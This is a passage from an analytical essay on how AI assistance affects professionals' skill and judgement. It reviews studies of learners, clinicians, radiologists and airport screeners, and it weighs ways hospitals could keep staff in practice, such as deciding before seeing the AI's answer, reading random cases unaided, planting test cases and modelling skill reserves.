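Most of the evidence on deskilling concerns technical skills, so it supports the argument about judgement only if the two are connected. Aristotle gives a reason to distinguish them. In a technical art, someone who makes a mistake on purpose is better than someone who makes it by accident, because the deliberate mistake does not show a lack of skill. In practical wisdom, the deliberate mistake is worse. A surgeon who botches an operation on purpose may have excellent technical skill, but he shows very poor judgement.

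Skill and judgement can also decline separately. A surgeon whose hands have become unsteady may still be the best judge of which patients should have surgery. The airline pilots in the simulator had more trouble with navigation than with flying by hand, but navigation problems have right answers, so the results do not show what happened to the pilots' judgement on questions without a right answer.

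Some judgements do depend on a technical skill, because the skill provides the facts to be weighed. In the case of the frail man of 85, the doctor's decision begins once someone has found the growth. If software finds it for her and her own searching gets worse, she can still weigh the risk of bleeding against his wishes. But if the software also estimated how dangerous each growth was, and after some years she no longer formed her own view, she would be weighing his wishes against a number she couldn't assess.

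Whether losing a skill damages judgement therefore depends on what the person used the skill for. Even if AI caused the fall in adenoma detection in Poland, the fall is not evidence that those doctors became worse at deciding what to do about the growths they found.

### Can delegation free judgement for harder matters?

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that delegation can sometimes protect judgement. It is mainly about opaque military systems, whose users cannot see how they reach their outputs. Wood and Rebera think people notice things such systems miss. For example, a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier without registering that he is bathing, a detail that might make a human hesitate to fire.

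Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a resource that fatigue, stress and too many decisions deplete during the day. They imagine a commander who can handle the threats she faces but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. She could then let an autonomous system shoot down incoming missiles and keep her attention for decisions that need it more. Without the system, she would get tired and make mistakes, perhaps without noticing the first ones.

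Wood and Rebera argue that a commander should avoid opaque systems by default and delegate to one only if she would otherwise run out of judgement before the important decisions were over. On an imaginary scale of remaining judgement from 100 to 0, a commander who has delegated should end the day close to 0. If she has plenty left, she delegated too much. They argue that this limits deskilling because people would use the systems only occasionally.

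Wood and Rebera show that AI can take over some decisions without reducing practice in judgement overall. A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps could spend longer finding out what the patient wants. But they present no measurements, and they describe a shortage of energy, for which they say a nap is sometimes the right decision. Rest does not help a trainee who never learned to judge the case.

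Following their rule also takes unusual restraint. A hospital that buys polyp-detection software will probably want doctors to use it for every patient, including the first one in the morning. Wood and Rebera concede that people may always delegate the same task first because it saves the most effort, and so lose the skill it requires. They hope self-reflection will help, but say there is no sure way to prevent this.

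The argument is less convincing for beginners. Wood and Rebera note that a veteran uses less judgement on a decision than a novice does. Suppose each has 100 points of judgement a day, and a decision takes 10 points for the novice and 4 for the veteran. The novice can then make 10 decisions a day and the veteran 25. If the novice delegates half of her decisions, she gets through today's work but gains less of the experience that would make later decisions need less judgement.

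The learner also needs judgement to know when to delegate. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) make this problem central to their account of medical training in *AI as Teammate*, and argue that the real mistake is to misclassify a task, for example by handing over work that the learner should do herself with some help. Beginners will find this mistake hard to avoid. The paper cites a study in which between 95% and 98% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done when examining virtual patients.

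### What happens to learners who use AI?

Several studies have compared how learners perform with AI and how they perform afterwards without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers tasks that required an unfamiliar programming library, then tested them on it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 school pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that guided them through hints, or without AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied customer-support staff who received suggested replies. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial by Pedersen and colleagues included seven doctors who were still learning.

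| Learners | Result while using AI | Result afterwards without it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Completed tasks with its help | Scored 50% on a quiz, against 67% for those who had worked without AI |
| Pupils with the chatbot | Practice scores 48% higher than without AI | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Pupils with the guided tutor | Practice scores 127% higher | No loss in the exam |
| Inexperienced support staff | Worked faster and better | Kept gains when the AI was unavailable |
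| Trainee endoscopists | Found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies, up from 31.9% | Found them in 36.3%, with no significant lasting change |

The pupils' results show that scores achieved with AI can be a misleading measure of learning. If pupils without AI had scored 40 out of 100 in both practice and the exam, those with the chatbot would have scored about 59 in practice but 33 in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the chatbot was helping them learn.

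The guided tutor avoided this harm, so AI assistance does not always prevent learning. But its pupils would have scored about 91 in practice and then done no better in the exam than pupils who had never used AI. They seem to have learned about as much with the tutor's hints as they would have without AI.

The engineers who asked the AI for explanations tended to score better on the quiz than those who let it do the work. This fits the results for the pupils, but it is weaker evidence. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned engineers to work with or without AI, but the engineers with AI chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more capable to begin with.

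The support staff had conditions that Kahneman and Klein would consider good for learning. Customers often have the same problems, and an agent soon sees whether a reply has worked. Each suggestion could therefore serve as a worked example that the agent tried out immediately and could remember when the system was down. By contrast, a trainee radiologist who accepts a mark may wait months for the result or never hear it. The call-centre study also mostly measured how quickly and how well staff resolved problems, which is quite different from deciding well when no rule settles the case.

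All seven Norwegian trainees found polyps more often with AI. When they stopped using it, three did worse than at the start, two did about the same and two did better. Two of the three who did worse performed only 17 and 25 colonoscopies in this last phase, so chance could easily explain their results.

The apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% is also partly because two trainees with above-average detection rates performed about half of the colonoscopies in the last phase. If each trainee counts equally, the average rate was 31.8% before AI, 38.6% with it and 30.1% afterwards. The patients were also older by then, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, in which doctors found fewer polyps. Pedersen and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) between the first and last phases, adjusting for which trainee did each colonoscopy but not for these changes in the patients. With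 a starting rate of 31.9%, that range is consistent with a final rate anywhere from 27% to 39%.

Even a firm finding of no change would be ambiguous for trainees, because people who are learning should improve. On average, about 17 months passed between the first and last phases. If the trainees would have improved in that time without AI, then no change means they missed out on that improvement. But they may have already stopped improving before the trial, since each had done at least 100 colonoscopies by then and they found more polyps than the experienced doctors did. A group of trainees who never used AI would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the trial had none.

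Learners can also acquire a false skill, which Tsim and colleagues call mis-skilling. They cite an experiment in which medical students saw misleading explanations from an AI. Their diagnoses were less accurate than those of students who saw no explanation, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. Mis-skilling may be harder to correct than never-skilling, because a trainee who knows she can't do something is more likely to ask for help.

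These studies measured technical skill or knowledge over periods of hours to months. None measured practical judgement, and no study seems to have followed it over years of work with AI. There is fairly good evidence, then, that AI can prevent people from learning a skill, but the claim that it prevents them from acquiring practical judgement is still inferred from philosophy and studies of other abilities.

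Researchers could test part of the claim by giving senior trainees written or acted cases that contain an important detail nobody mentions, such as a patient who agrees to every proposal but is plainly frightened. They could then compare how many trainees notice it in hospitals that introduced AI early and in hospitals that introduced it late. This would measure whether trainees see what matters in a case, which is easier to score than whether they make the best decision.

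### Is all human judgement worth preserving?

Even if AI prevents people from acquiring judgement, some human judgement may not be worth acquiring. Kahneman and Klein describe a review by Paul Meehl (1954) of about 20 studies that compared professionals' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the professionals had.

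One reason is that people are inconsistent. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test results and compared the two on new cases. The models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each model was based entirely on its clinician's judgements, but it applied the clinician's approach the same way every time.

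Experience does not always correct such faults. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau, which found that experienced court judges, personnel selectors and college admissions officers performed poorly, while accountants, test pilots and livestock judges showed expertise. If a recruiter's intuition about candidates was never reliable, a company with a better method loses little when her successor doesn't develop it. In fields such as long-term political forecasting, there may be no better method, because a statistical model could not predict the events either.

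Meehl's and Goldberg's comparisons only cover questions with an agreed right answer. A formula can predict more accurately than a doctor whether a growth will become cancerous. But whether to remove the growth from a frail man of 85 has no agreed right answer until someone has decided how much a year of life is worth to him compared with a week in hospital.

This reply can also protect bad habits, since a professional could call any prejudice "practical judgement" and refuse to have it tested. Kahneman and Klein describe a partial safeguard, which is that researchers who study experts at work often identify them by their colleagues' opinion but also look for evidence of success. Firefighters might say that a fire would have spread less under another captain. Colleagues can share a mistaken belief, so their opinion is better evidence of skill when results support it.

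A hospital could therefore reasonably rely on software instead of its doctors to predict which growths will become dangerous, if the software does this better. The doctors would still have to learn what to do with the prediction when the patient is old, frightened or likely to die of something else first.

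## Which human roles yield good labels and keep judgement in practice?

The table compares seven roles that a hospital could give its radiologists alongside the software, by the labels and the practice each role provides. Labels are representative if they come from the ordinary mix of cases, so that the model's error rate on them is close to its overall error rate.

| Role | Independent labels? | Representative labels? | Practice without AI | Main cost | Evidence |
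|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the AI's answer | No | Yes, if people review every case | Almost none | A short review of each case | Many experiments in which people accept wrong answers |
| Deciding first, then seeing the AI's answer | Yes, if someone saves the first answer | Yes | Every case | Full reading time | Several short experiments, some with professionals |
| Deciding a random share without AI | Yes | Yes | As much as the share allows | Extra time and some extra errors | Mostly statistical reasoning |
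| Taking only cases on which the model is unsure | Yes, if its answer stays hidden | No | Difficult cases only | Low | Mostly statistical reasoning |
| Catching planted errors | No new labels | No | Some, with immediate feedback | Preparing and reading the cases | A large airport study, less clear results for mammograms |
| Labelling in a separate team | Yes | Yes, if the sample is random | Only for the team | Full reading time | Common in research, though experts often disagree |
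| Practising on simulators | No new labels | No | As much as the hospital schedules | Staff time and a library of cases | Good for technical skills, little on practical judgement |

### Approving an answer or giving one first

Approving the AI's answer takes the least effort, but reviewers let through many of its errors. They may also stop recording their doubts. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people almost stopped answering "I don't know" once they had access to AI advice, although the advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy helped, but people still admitted ignorance much less often than those without AI. This was true whether they had to ask for the advice or saw it automatically. An "I don't know" is useful to developers because a case that a competent reader can't classify may need a better image or a different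 category.

An alternative is to make people answer before they see the AI's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, after waiting 30 seconds or after clicking a button.

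| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 57% | 27% |

The three designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. The designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. People tended to dislike and distrust the designs that protected them best against the AI's errors. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from the designs.

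The 27% refers to final answers, but the first answer matters more for labels. Someone who picks the right ingredient and then switches to the AI's wrong one has still given a correct independent label, as long as the software saves that first answer.

People's first answers, given before they see the AI's, can be as good as answers given without AI. Students in the knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues answered this way. Judged against the public labels, their first answers were right 60.4% of the time, the same as in the session without AI. Judged against the panel's grades, they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 78.4% without AI. Expecting help apparently didn't make the students try less hard, but each used the AI in only one session. A radiologist who has expected help every day for a year might behave differently.

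Professionals may hardly change their first answers after seeing an AI's. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight gave their own answers before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, the eleven reported it 71% of the time and the eight 65%. The eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of the answers that had disagreed with it.

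The AI therefore had almost no influence on their labels, but they also made little use of it, even though it was more accurate than they were. The AI alone was right on 94% of findings, compared with 91% for the first group and 90% for the second. The difference between the two groups was too small for the experiment to measure reliably.

Other experts change their minds much more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts moved, on average, about halfway from their own assessment towards the AI's, and moved further under time pressure. People usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, according to research cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. A hospital should therefore train or test the model only on the answer an expert gives before seeing the AI's, and treat the patient according to the answer the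 expert gives afterwards.

Patients still seem to benefit from the AI when doctors decide first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. Doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found large gains both when doctors decided first and when they used AI throughout. However, junior specialists worked one way and residents the other, so we can't tell from the results which way is better.

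A clinician can influence a chatbot as well. If she shares her diagnosis first and the chatbot agrees, its agreement is weak evidence that she is right. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) includes instructions for a chatbot to ask, before it begins, whether the clinician wants to share her assessment. If she declines, it analyses the case first and then invites her to add her reasoning.

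The main drawback of deciding first is time. A radiologist who has to read every image before seeing the software's marks loses most of the time it could save her. A hurried radiologist could also enter any answer just to see the AI's. Recording how long she takes would catch some of these answers, but a fast answer isn't always careless. In the knee study's session without AI, the students answered in under three seconds on 18.8% of images, and these images tended to be easy.

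### Random cases or uncertain ones?

A hospital that can't afford to have people read every case has to choose which cases they read. In active learning, developers ask people to label the cases expected to improve the model most, often those where its predictions are least certain. Models that defer to people pass them much the same cases, but to improve decisions rather than labels.

Which cases people label affects what the labels are useful for. Suppose a model decides 20,000 cases a year and gets 1,000 wrong. The 2,000 cases where its confidence is lowest contain 600 of these errors, and the other 18,000 contain 400. People have time to label 2,000 cases.

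| | 2,000 random cases | 2,000 least certain cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that people can correct | About 100 | 600 |
| Error rate on these cases | About 5% | 30% |
| Confident errors found | About 40 | None |

The uncertain cases provide six times as many corrections, which makes them better for retraining. But a developer who took them as typical would think the model was wrong 30% of the time, when the true rate is 5%. Reviewing only the uncertain cases would also miss the 400 errors the model made with confidence. This is a serious gap because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, current AI models are often overconfident even when wrong.

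For measurement, the hospital can largely resolve the conflict by labelling both uncertain and random cases. It could label all 2,000 uncertain cases and a random 900 of the other 18,000. It should find about 20 errors among the 900. Each of the 900 represents 20 cases, so the hospital would estimate 400 errors among the 18,000. Adding the 600 errors among the uncertain cases gives a total of 1,000. With 2,900 labels, the hospital gets all 600 corrections and an estimate of the overall error rate about as precise as the one from 2,000 random cases. This works only if every case has some chance of selection and the hospital knows what that chance is.

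The conflict is harder to resolve for practice. A radiologist who sees only uncertain cases gets more experience of the ones where judgement matters most. But she no longer sees the ordinary images that taught her what a healthy breast looks like, and may come to expect every image to be suspicious. If the software fails, she has to return to a queue in which nearly every image is normal. A random share of cases keeps her used to that queue, but she may wait months for one that tests her judgement.

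Tasks for trainees may need to be chosen in another way. Tsim and colleagues propose that learners do some tasks only with a human expert, either because the task needs ethical or relational judgement or because they would lose too much by leaving it to AI. This is a framework without new data, but it points to a weakness in both methods. Random selection ignores what a particular trainee needs to learn, and a model's uncertainty is only a weak guide to it.

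Handling a steady supply of difficult cases may also be unpleasant. Tomašev and colleagues cite promising research on AI systems that delegate tasks to people, but also studies that link existing systems in ride-hailing and logistics to stress and worse jobs. Those systems manage drivers and couriers rather than doctors, but a hospital that gave doctors only the hardest cases would still have to allow more time for each.

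### Can planted errors keep people alert?

Airports have long tested security officers with invented cases during ordinary work. Many use threat image projection, in which a computer adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the officer reports a threat, the system immediately shows her whether it was fictional. She then has to inspect the bag again without the added picture. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of people who watched radar screens or inspected industrial products.

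Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 officers at a European airport. The system had added a threat to 2.9% of images. The researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who found more of the projected threats also found more of the real ones. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

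The scores overstated how many real threats officers would find, because the projected threats were easier to spot. Some projected threats also looked artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimated that without badly aligned threats, the share of projected threats officers missed would have been only slightly higher, at 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

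It takes many planted cases to compare individuals. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance and not chance. Officers needed about 100 projected threats each to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. For decisions with consequences for the officer, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 threats on average. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

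kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If a test of 100 threats has a reliability of r = 0.7, a test of only 10 threats (k = 0.1) has a reliability of about 0.19, so chance would account for more than four-fifths of the variation between officers' scores.

Planted cases work in hospitals too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a breast-screening service's normal work over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but nobody told them which cases were planted. The researchers gave the cases fictitious names and kept them out of the official records. A radiologist learned that a case was planted only if she tried to enter an abnormal report.

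The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer, and missed only 12%. Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how rarely cancer appears in ordinary screening, since people tend to overlook what they seldom find. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, but whatever the cause, a hospital that tested its radiologists only in special sessions could badly overestimate how well they perform at work.

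This also suggests that planting many more cases might help people find real ones. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tried this with students and other volunteers, who looked for letters or blurred discs on a noisy background. In one condition, two people examined each image, and 4% of the images had a target. In the other, one person examined each image, but planted targets raised the share to 44%. The workload was about the same in both conditions.

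With planted targets, people found more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report a target, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling targets from background. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. But they compared planting with double reading, so their result shows only that planting was no clear improvement on a second reader. It leaves open whether planting helps where one person reads each image.

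A hospital that uses AI could also test its radiologists by planting wrong suggestions. For example, it could take an old mammogram with a confirmed cancer, remove the software's mark and see whether the radiologist still finds the cancer. People using AI tend to miss this kind of error. The hospital should use old cases because a false suggestion about a current patient could harm her if nobody corrected it in time.

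Planted cases add no new labels, since the hospital already knows the answers, but it can use them to estimate how reliable people's labels are. If radiologists catch 60% of planted omissions, the hospital has reason to think that they miss about 40% of similar real ones and that those patients are being recorded as healthy.

### A separate team or a simulator

A separate team can give independent and representative labels without affecting anyone's treatment, but the work needs some care. When Baltay and colleagues asked three readers to grade the 50 knee X-rays, they added ten images likely to be doubtful, so the readers would not expect every knee to be clearly healthy or diseased. The readers seldom agreed exactly, but their grades were within one step of each other 84% of the time.

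If the same few specialists do all the labelling, only they stay in practice. The hospital could avoid this by having all its radiologists take turns. Each would spend a few hours a month reading cases that a colleague had already decided with AI.

Simulators let trainees practise without waiting for suitable patients. A trainee can see ten rare cancers in an afternoon and learn at once which ones she missed. The evidence comes from airports as well as the medical research that Gan and Gan cite. In *How useful are assisted target recognition algorithms and training*, Sterchi (2017) reports that computer-based training has repeatedly improved the detection of threats in passengers' bags. Schwaninger and Wales found that officers performed better a year later with training software that gets harder as they improve.

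Short practice sessions during work may help too. Chen and Howe describe experiments in which people searched images that rarely contained a weapon, interrupted by blocks of 40 images in which half did. The participants received feedback on these blocks, and afterwards they missed rare weapons no more often than common ones. They also raised more false alarms in that experiment, but two later studies, of cervical-cancer screeners and baggage officers, found a real improvement in accuracy. The effect fades within a few dozen images, so a single hour of practice won't keep people alert for months.

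Simulators can also show people that they are less accurate than they think. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 80 student teams working on simulated patients. The teams' diagnostic accuracy ranged from 23% to 74%, but their confidence ranged from 71% to 86%. Discussing the case within the team narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but did not close it. Training like this may make people more willing to question their own judgement.

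### What would a random share cost?

This example shows what a random share of unaided decisions would provide. All the inputs are assumptions, and a real hospital would have to measure its own.

| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cases a year | 20,000 |
| Readers | 20 |
| Cases with disease | 1% |
| Share read without AI | 10% |
| Time per case with and without AI | 2 and 6 minutes |
| Diseased cases missed with and without AI | 10% and 15% |

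The hospital gets 2,000 independent labels a year, and each reader gets 100 cases without AI. At four extra minutes per case, this adds about 133 hours a year, or less than seven hours per reader. Of the 2,000 patients, 20 have the disease. Readers would miss three of them without AI and two with it, so the arrangement results in one extra missed case a year.

The labels measure the model's error rate much more precisely than the share of disease that readers find by themselves. If the model is wrong in 5% of all cases, 2,000 random labels are enough to estimate that rate to within about one percentage point. But the readers' detection rate has to be estimated from only 20 diseased patients. If that rate is 85%, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / 20, or about 8 percentage points. The hospital could easily miss a fall from 85%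 to 75% in a year. It would also have to follow up patients to learn about any disease that both the reader and the model had missed.

Planting 200 old cases with confirmed disease would reduce the standard error to about 2.5 points. Reading them would take another 20 hours, at six minutes each. The hospital could then probably detect a fall of ten points in the group's performance. It still couldn't compare individual readers, because each would see only ten planted cases. If the airport figures applied, reaching a reliability of 0.7 would take each reader ten years.

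Planting cases would probably also make readers search harder. Readers have to examine the planted cases without AI, so adding them to the 2,000 unaided cases would raise the share with disease from 1% to 10%. Evans and colleagues thought that radiologists would notice a rise to 10% immediately. Readers would then probably miss less than usual, so the estimate would be more precise but too favourable. The hospital could plant fewer cases each year and combine the results across years, but it would then take longer to notice a decline.

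### Is it fair to withhold an aid that helps?

Even one extra missed case could be someone's cancer. The patient takes the risk, while most of the benefit goes to future patients. In the hospital's favour, a random draw gives every patient the same small risk, and patients as a group are safer if their doctors can still notice when the software fails. A patient who loses the draw could reasonably reply that the hospital should keep its doctors in practice some other way.

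Withholding the AI's answer can do much more harm than in the example. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.31 times higher with AI. If pathologists were right 80% of the time without it, they would be right about 90% of the time with it, so withholding it for 2,000 patients would cause about 200 extra wrong diagnoses. It would also prevent very little harm, because pathologists in the trial changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the AI's answer in only 0.6% of readings.

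The hospital can get the same amount of practice in safer ways. The table uses the assumptions from the example.

| Arrangement | Independent labels | Unaided readings per reader | Extra hours | Extra missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% read without AI | 2,000 | 100 | 133 | 1 |
| 10% decided first, then checked with AI | 2,000 | 100 | 133, plus time to settle disagreements | Probably less than 1 |
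| All cases decided first, then checked with AI | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,333, plus time to settle disagreements | Probably very few |
| 10% read again later without AI | 2,000 | 100 | 200 | None |

Checking with AI afterwards protects patients only if readers act on its warnings. When the AI disagreed with the veterinary radiologists, they changed their answers about one time in 20. A hospital whose readers changed their answers as rarely would need another doctor to settle disagreements before the result was released.

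The last arrangement looks best for mammograms. Every patient gets the AI-aided reading, and a second radiologist later reads a random tenth of the cases without seeing the first result. This takes about 67 hours more than withholding the AI, because the second reading is all extra work. But it might find some cancers that the aided readers missed, in time to call those patients back.

Rereading is less realistic, however. A radiologist who knows that a colleague has already decided the case may take less care, or may search harder than usual in the hope of catching a mistake. For tasks such as colonoscopy, a second doctor can review only the recording.

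For such tasks, a hospital may have to withhold the aid from some patients to keep its doctors practising the whole procedure. This is easiest to justify when the aid's benefit is small or uncertain, as it was at the Polish centres, where doing some procedures unaided would also help show whether the software was still useful. The hospital should tell patients about the arrangement and let them refuse. It could also exclude high-risk patients from the unaided group, but the remaining labels would then not show how well the model or the doctors do with those patients.

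## How much practice is enough, and who will pay for it?

Keeping radiologists in practice costs money every year, and the hospital may never need the skill it pays for. In the earlier example, having people read a tenth of the cases without AI took 133 extra hours a year. Whether that is the right amount depends on how well readers must perform when the software fails, how fast their skill fades and how long new training takes to work. Gan and Gan's model connects these quantities, and a hospital could apply it to its own figures.

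### Measuring skill without the software

A radiologist who called every image suspicious would find every cancer, so the share of cancers she finds is not enough to measure her skill. Researchers often use a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which also counts false alarms:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of bad cases a reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good cases she flags. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reader who flags half of the bad cases and 5% of the good ones has a d′ of 1.645. A reader who flags the same share of good and bad cases has a d′ of 0.

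Gan and Gan use the square of d′ because the squares add when sources of evidence are independent. Suppose reviewers find 50.0% of errors alone and 91.1% with software, with 5% false alarms in both cases. Their d′² is 2.71 alone and 8.96 with the software, so the software adds 6.25. If people with no training in the task have a d′² of 0.25, the reviewers' trained skill accounts for the remaining 2.46 of the 2.71.

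### Why better software leads to less practice

A little trained skill improves detection much more when the software is weak than when it is strong. By Gan and Gan's formula, the first unit of skill raises detection from 47% to 59% if the software adds 2.25 to d′², but only from 99.1% to 99.4% if the software adds 16. When no software is working, that unit raises detection from 13% to 30%.

This is why, in Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with better software was so poorly prepared for a failure. The full results cover three organisations that differ only in their software. Each minimises its total expected cost, including the harm from missed errors. The inputs are all invented and include a 15% loss of skill each period unless staff replenish it.

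| | Weak software | Medium software | Strong software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's contribution to d′² | 2.25 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Skill the staff keep | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors found while the software works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors found when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors found five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |

The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because the software saves more than the loss costs. Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organisation with strong software misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with weak software. The organisation with strong software does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% of errors and the other misses 23.0%.

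An organisation may still want a guaranteed minimum, such as finding half of all errors even on the first day of a failure. In the simulation, this adds no cost with weak or medium software. With strong software, it raises the cost per period from 0.70 to about 0.81, or 15%. If the three organisations start with the same level of skill, the one with weak software pays 1.84, more than twice as much, so the savings from strong software could easily pay for the practice.

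Organisations that don't bear the full harm of their errors will provide even less practice. If the organisation with medium software bears only 30% of the harm, it keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46 and finds 23% of errors when the software fails. Stricter liability would give it a reason to keep more skill, but liability alone would not secure the minimum, since the organisation with strong software bears all the harm and still finds only 21.5% of errors.

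The length of failures matters too. Software that is down a fifth of the time may fail often and briefly, or rarely and for a long time. New training is more useful in a long failure, because the software will probably still be down when the training takes effect. A hospital therefore needs more than a supplier's average uptime figure to decide how much skill to keep.

The central result depends on skill and software being substitutes. If software produced signs that only an expert could interpret, better software could make expertise more valuable. In Gan and Gan's model, this can happen when the organisation tolerates very few false alarms and detection is below one half.

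### How large must the reserve be?

A promise to retrain staff after a failure does not protect the cases that arrive before the training works. Suppose the hospital needs a skill level of K throughout a failure, a share q of its staff's skill survives each period, and new training first counts L periods after the failure begins. If no earlier training is due to finish in the meantime, the hospital must start with at least

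K / q^(L − 1).

Gan and Gan give an example in which K is 1, q is 90% and L is 4. A hospital that starts with exactly 1 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before training begins to count. To have 1 left in the last of these periods, it needs to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. If training took 12 periods to count instead of 4, it would need to start with about 3.19.

These units are easier to understand as detection rates. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, staff need a trained skill of 2.46 to find half of all errors. Multiplying that by 1.372 gives 3.37, which corresponds to finding about 60% of errors. So in this example, staff who must never fall below 50% have to be able to find about 60% when the failure begins.

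The hospital needs a smaller reserve if trainees will qualify during the failure, or if working by hand restores some skill. It needs a larger one if experienced staff are likely to leave.

### Could a hospital notice that its reserve was shrinking?

An organisation could test its readers on new cases with known answers, including planted ones, but the tests have to be large. With 100 bad cases and 100 good ones, the standard error for the organisation with medium software is about 0.25 for d′ and about 0.8 for d′². This is precise enough to distinguish its d′² of 2.71 from the 8.56 it would need to find 90% of errors.

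The test could not detect one period's loss of skill, which is 0.37 if nobody practises. By the same approximation, a hospital would need about 7,000 bad and 7,000 good cases in each of two tests to have a good chance of detecting it. After five periods the loss would be about 1.37, and roughly 400 of each per test would be enough. The hospital must therefore choose between a very large test and a long wait during which its reserve may fall too low.

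Good cases are worth adding because they are usually easier to find and contribute most of the uncertainty when false alarms are rare. Raising their number from 100 to 400 reduces the standard error of d′ from 0.25 to 0.16. The hospital also has to test people on the kinds of cases they would face if the software failed. If it fails because a new scanner produces unfamiliar images, a high score on familiar images gives little assurance that people can read the new ones.

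The same cases can reveal problems with the software and with how people use it. If the software's own d′ is lower on recent cases than on earlier ones, the software has become less informative, even if nobody has reported a fault. If the software does well alone but adds little when people use it, they may be deferring to it, or it may rely on the same evidence as they do.

Gan and Gan also propose a trial to test whether lost practice causes skill to decline. Teams would receive the software in random order, and researchers would track their practice and test them without it. Some randomly chosen teams would also get extra training. If the extra training prevented a decline, lost practice would be the likely cause. The colonoscopy and pilot studies show only that unaided performance can be weak after people use automation. They don't establish how fast skill fades or how much practice preserves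 it.

### Will employers pay if workers can leave?

A hospital that trains a radiologist may lose her to another hospital. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms in a competitive market will not pay to teach skills that are useful to any employer, because trained workers can earn the full value of those skills elsewhere. Workers would pay instead, by accepting lower wages while they learn.

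Singh and colleagues apply this problem to AI. In their two-period model, a firm chooses how much of the work to route through a worker who is less productive than the AI. Involving her lowers output today but builds skill for later. Let γ be the rate at which she loses skill, φ the rate at which she learns and π the chance that the AI fails. To keep her skill constant, the firm must route through her a share of the work equal to

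γ / (φπ + γ).

With γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, which Singh and colleagues use in some illustrations, the share is 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time and 92% if it fails only 5% of the time. When the AI is more reliable, the firm needs the worker less, but she also has fewer chances to practise alone, so she needs more of the remaining work to stay at the same level.

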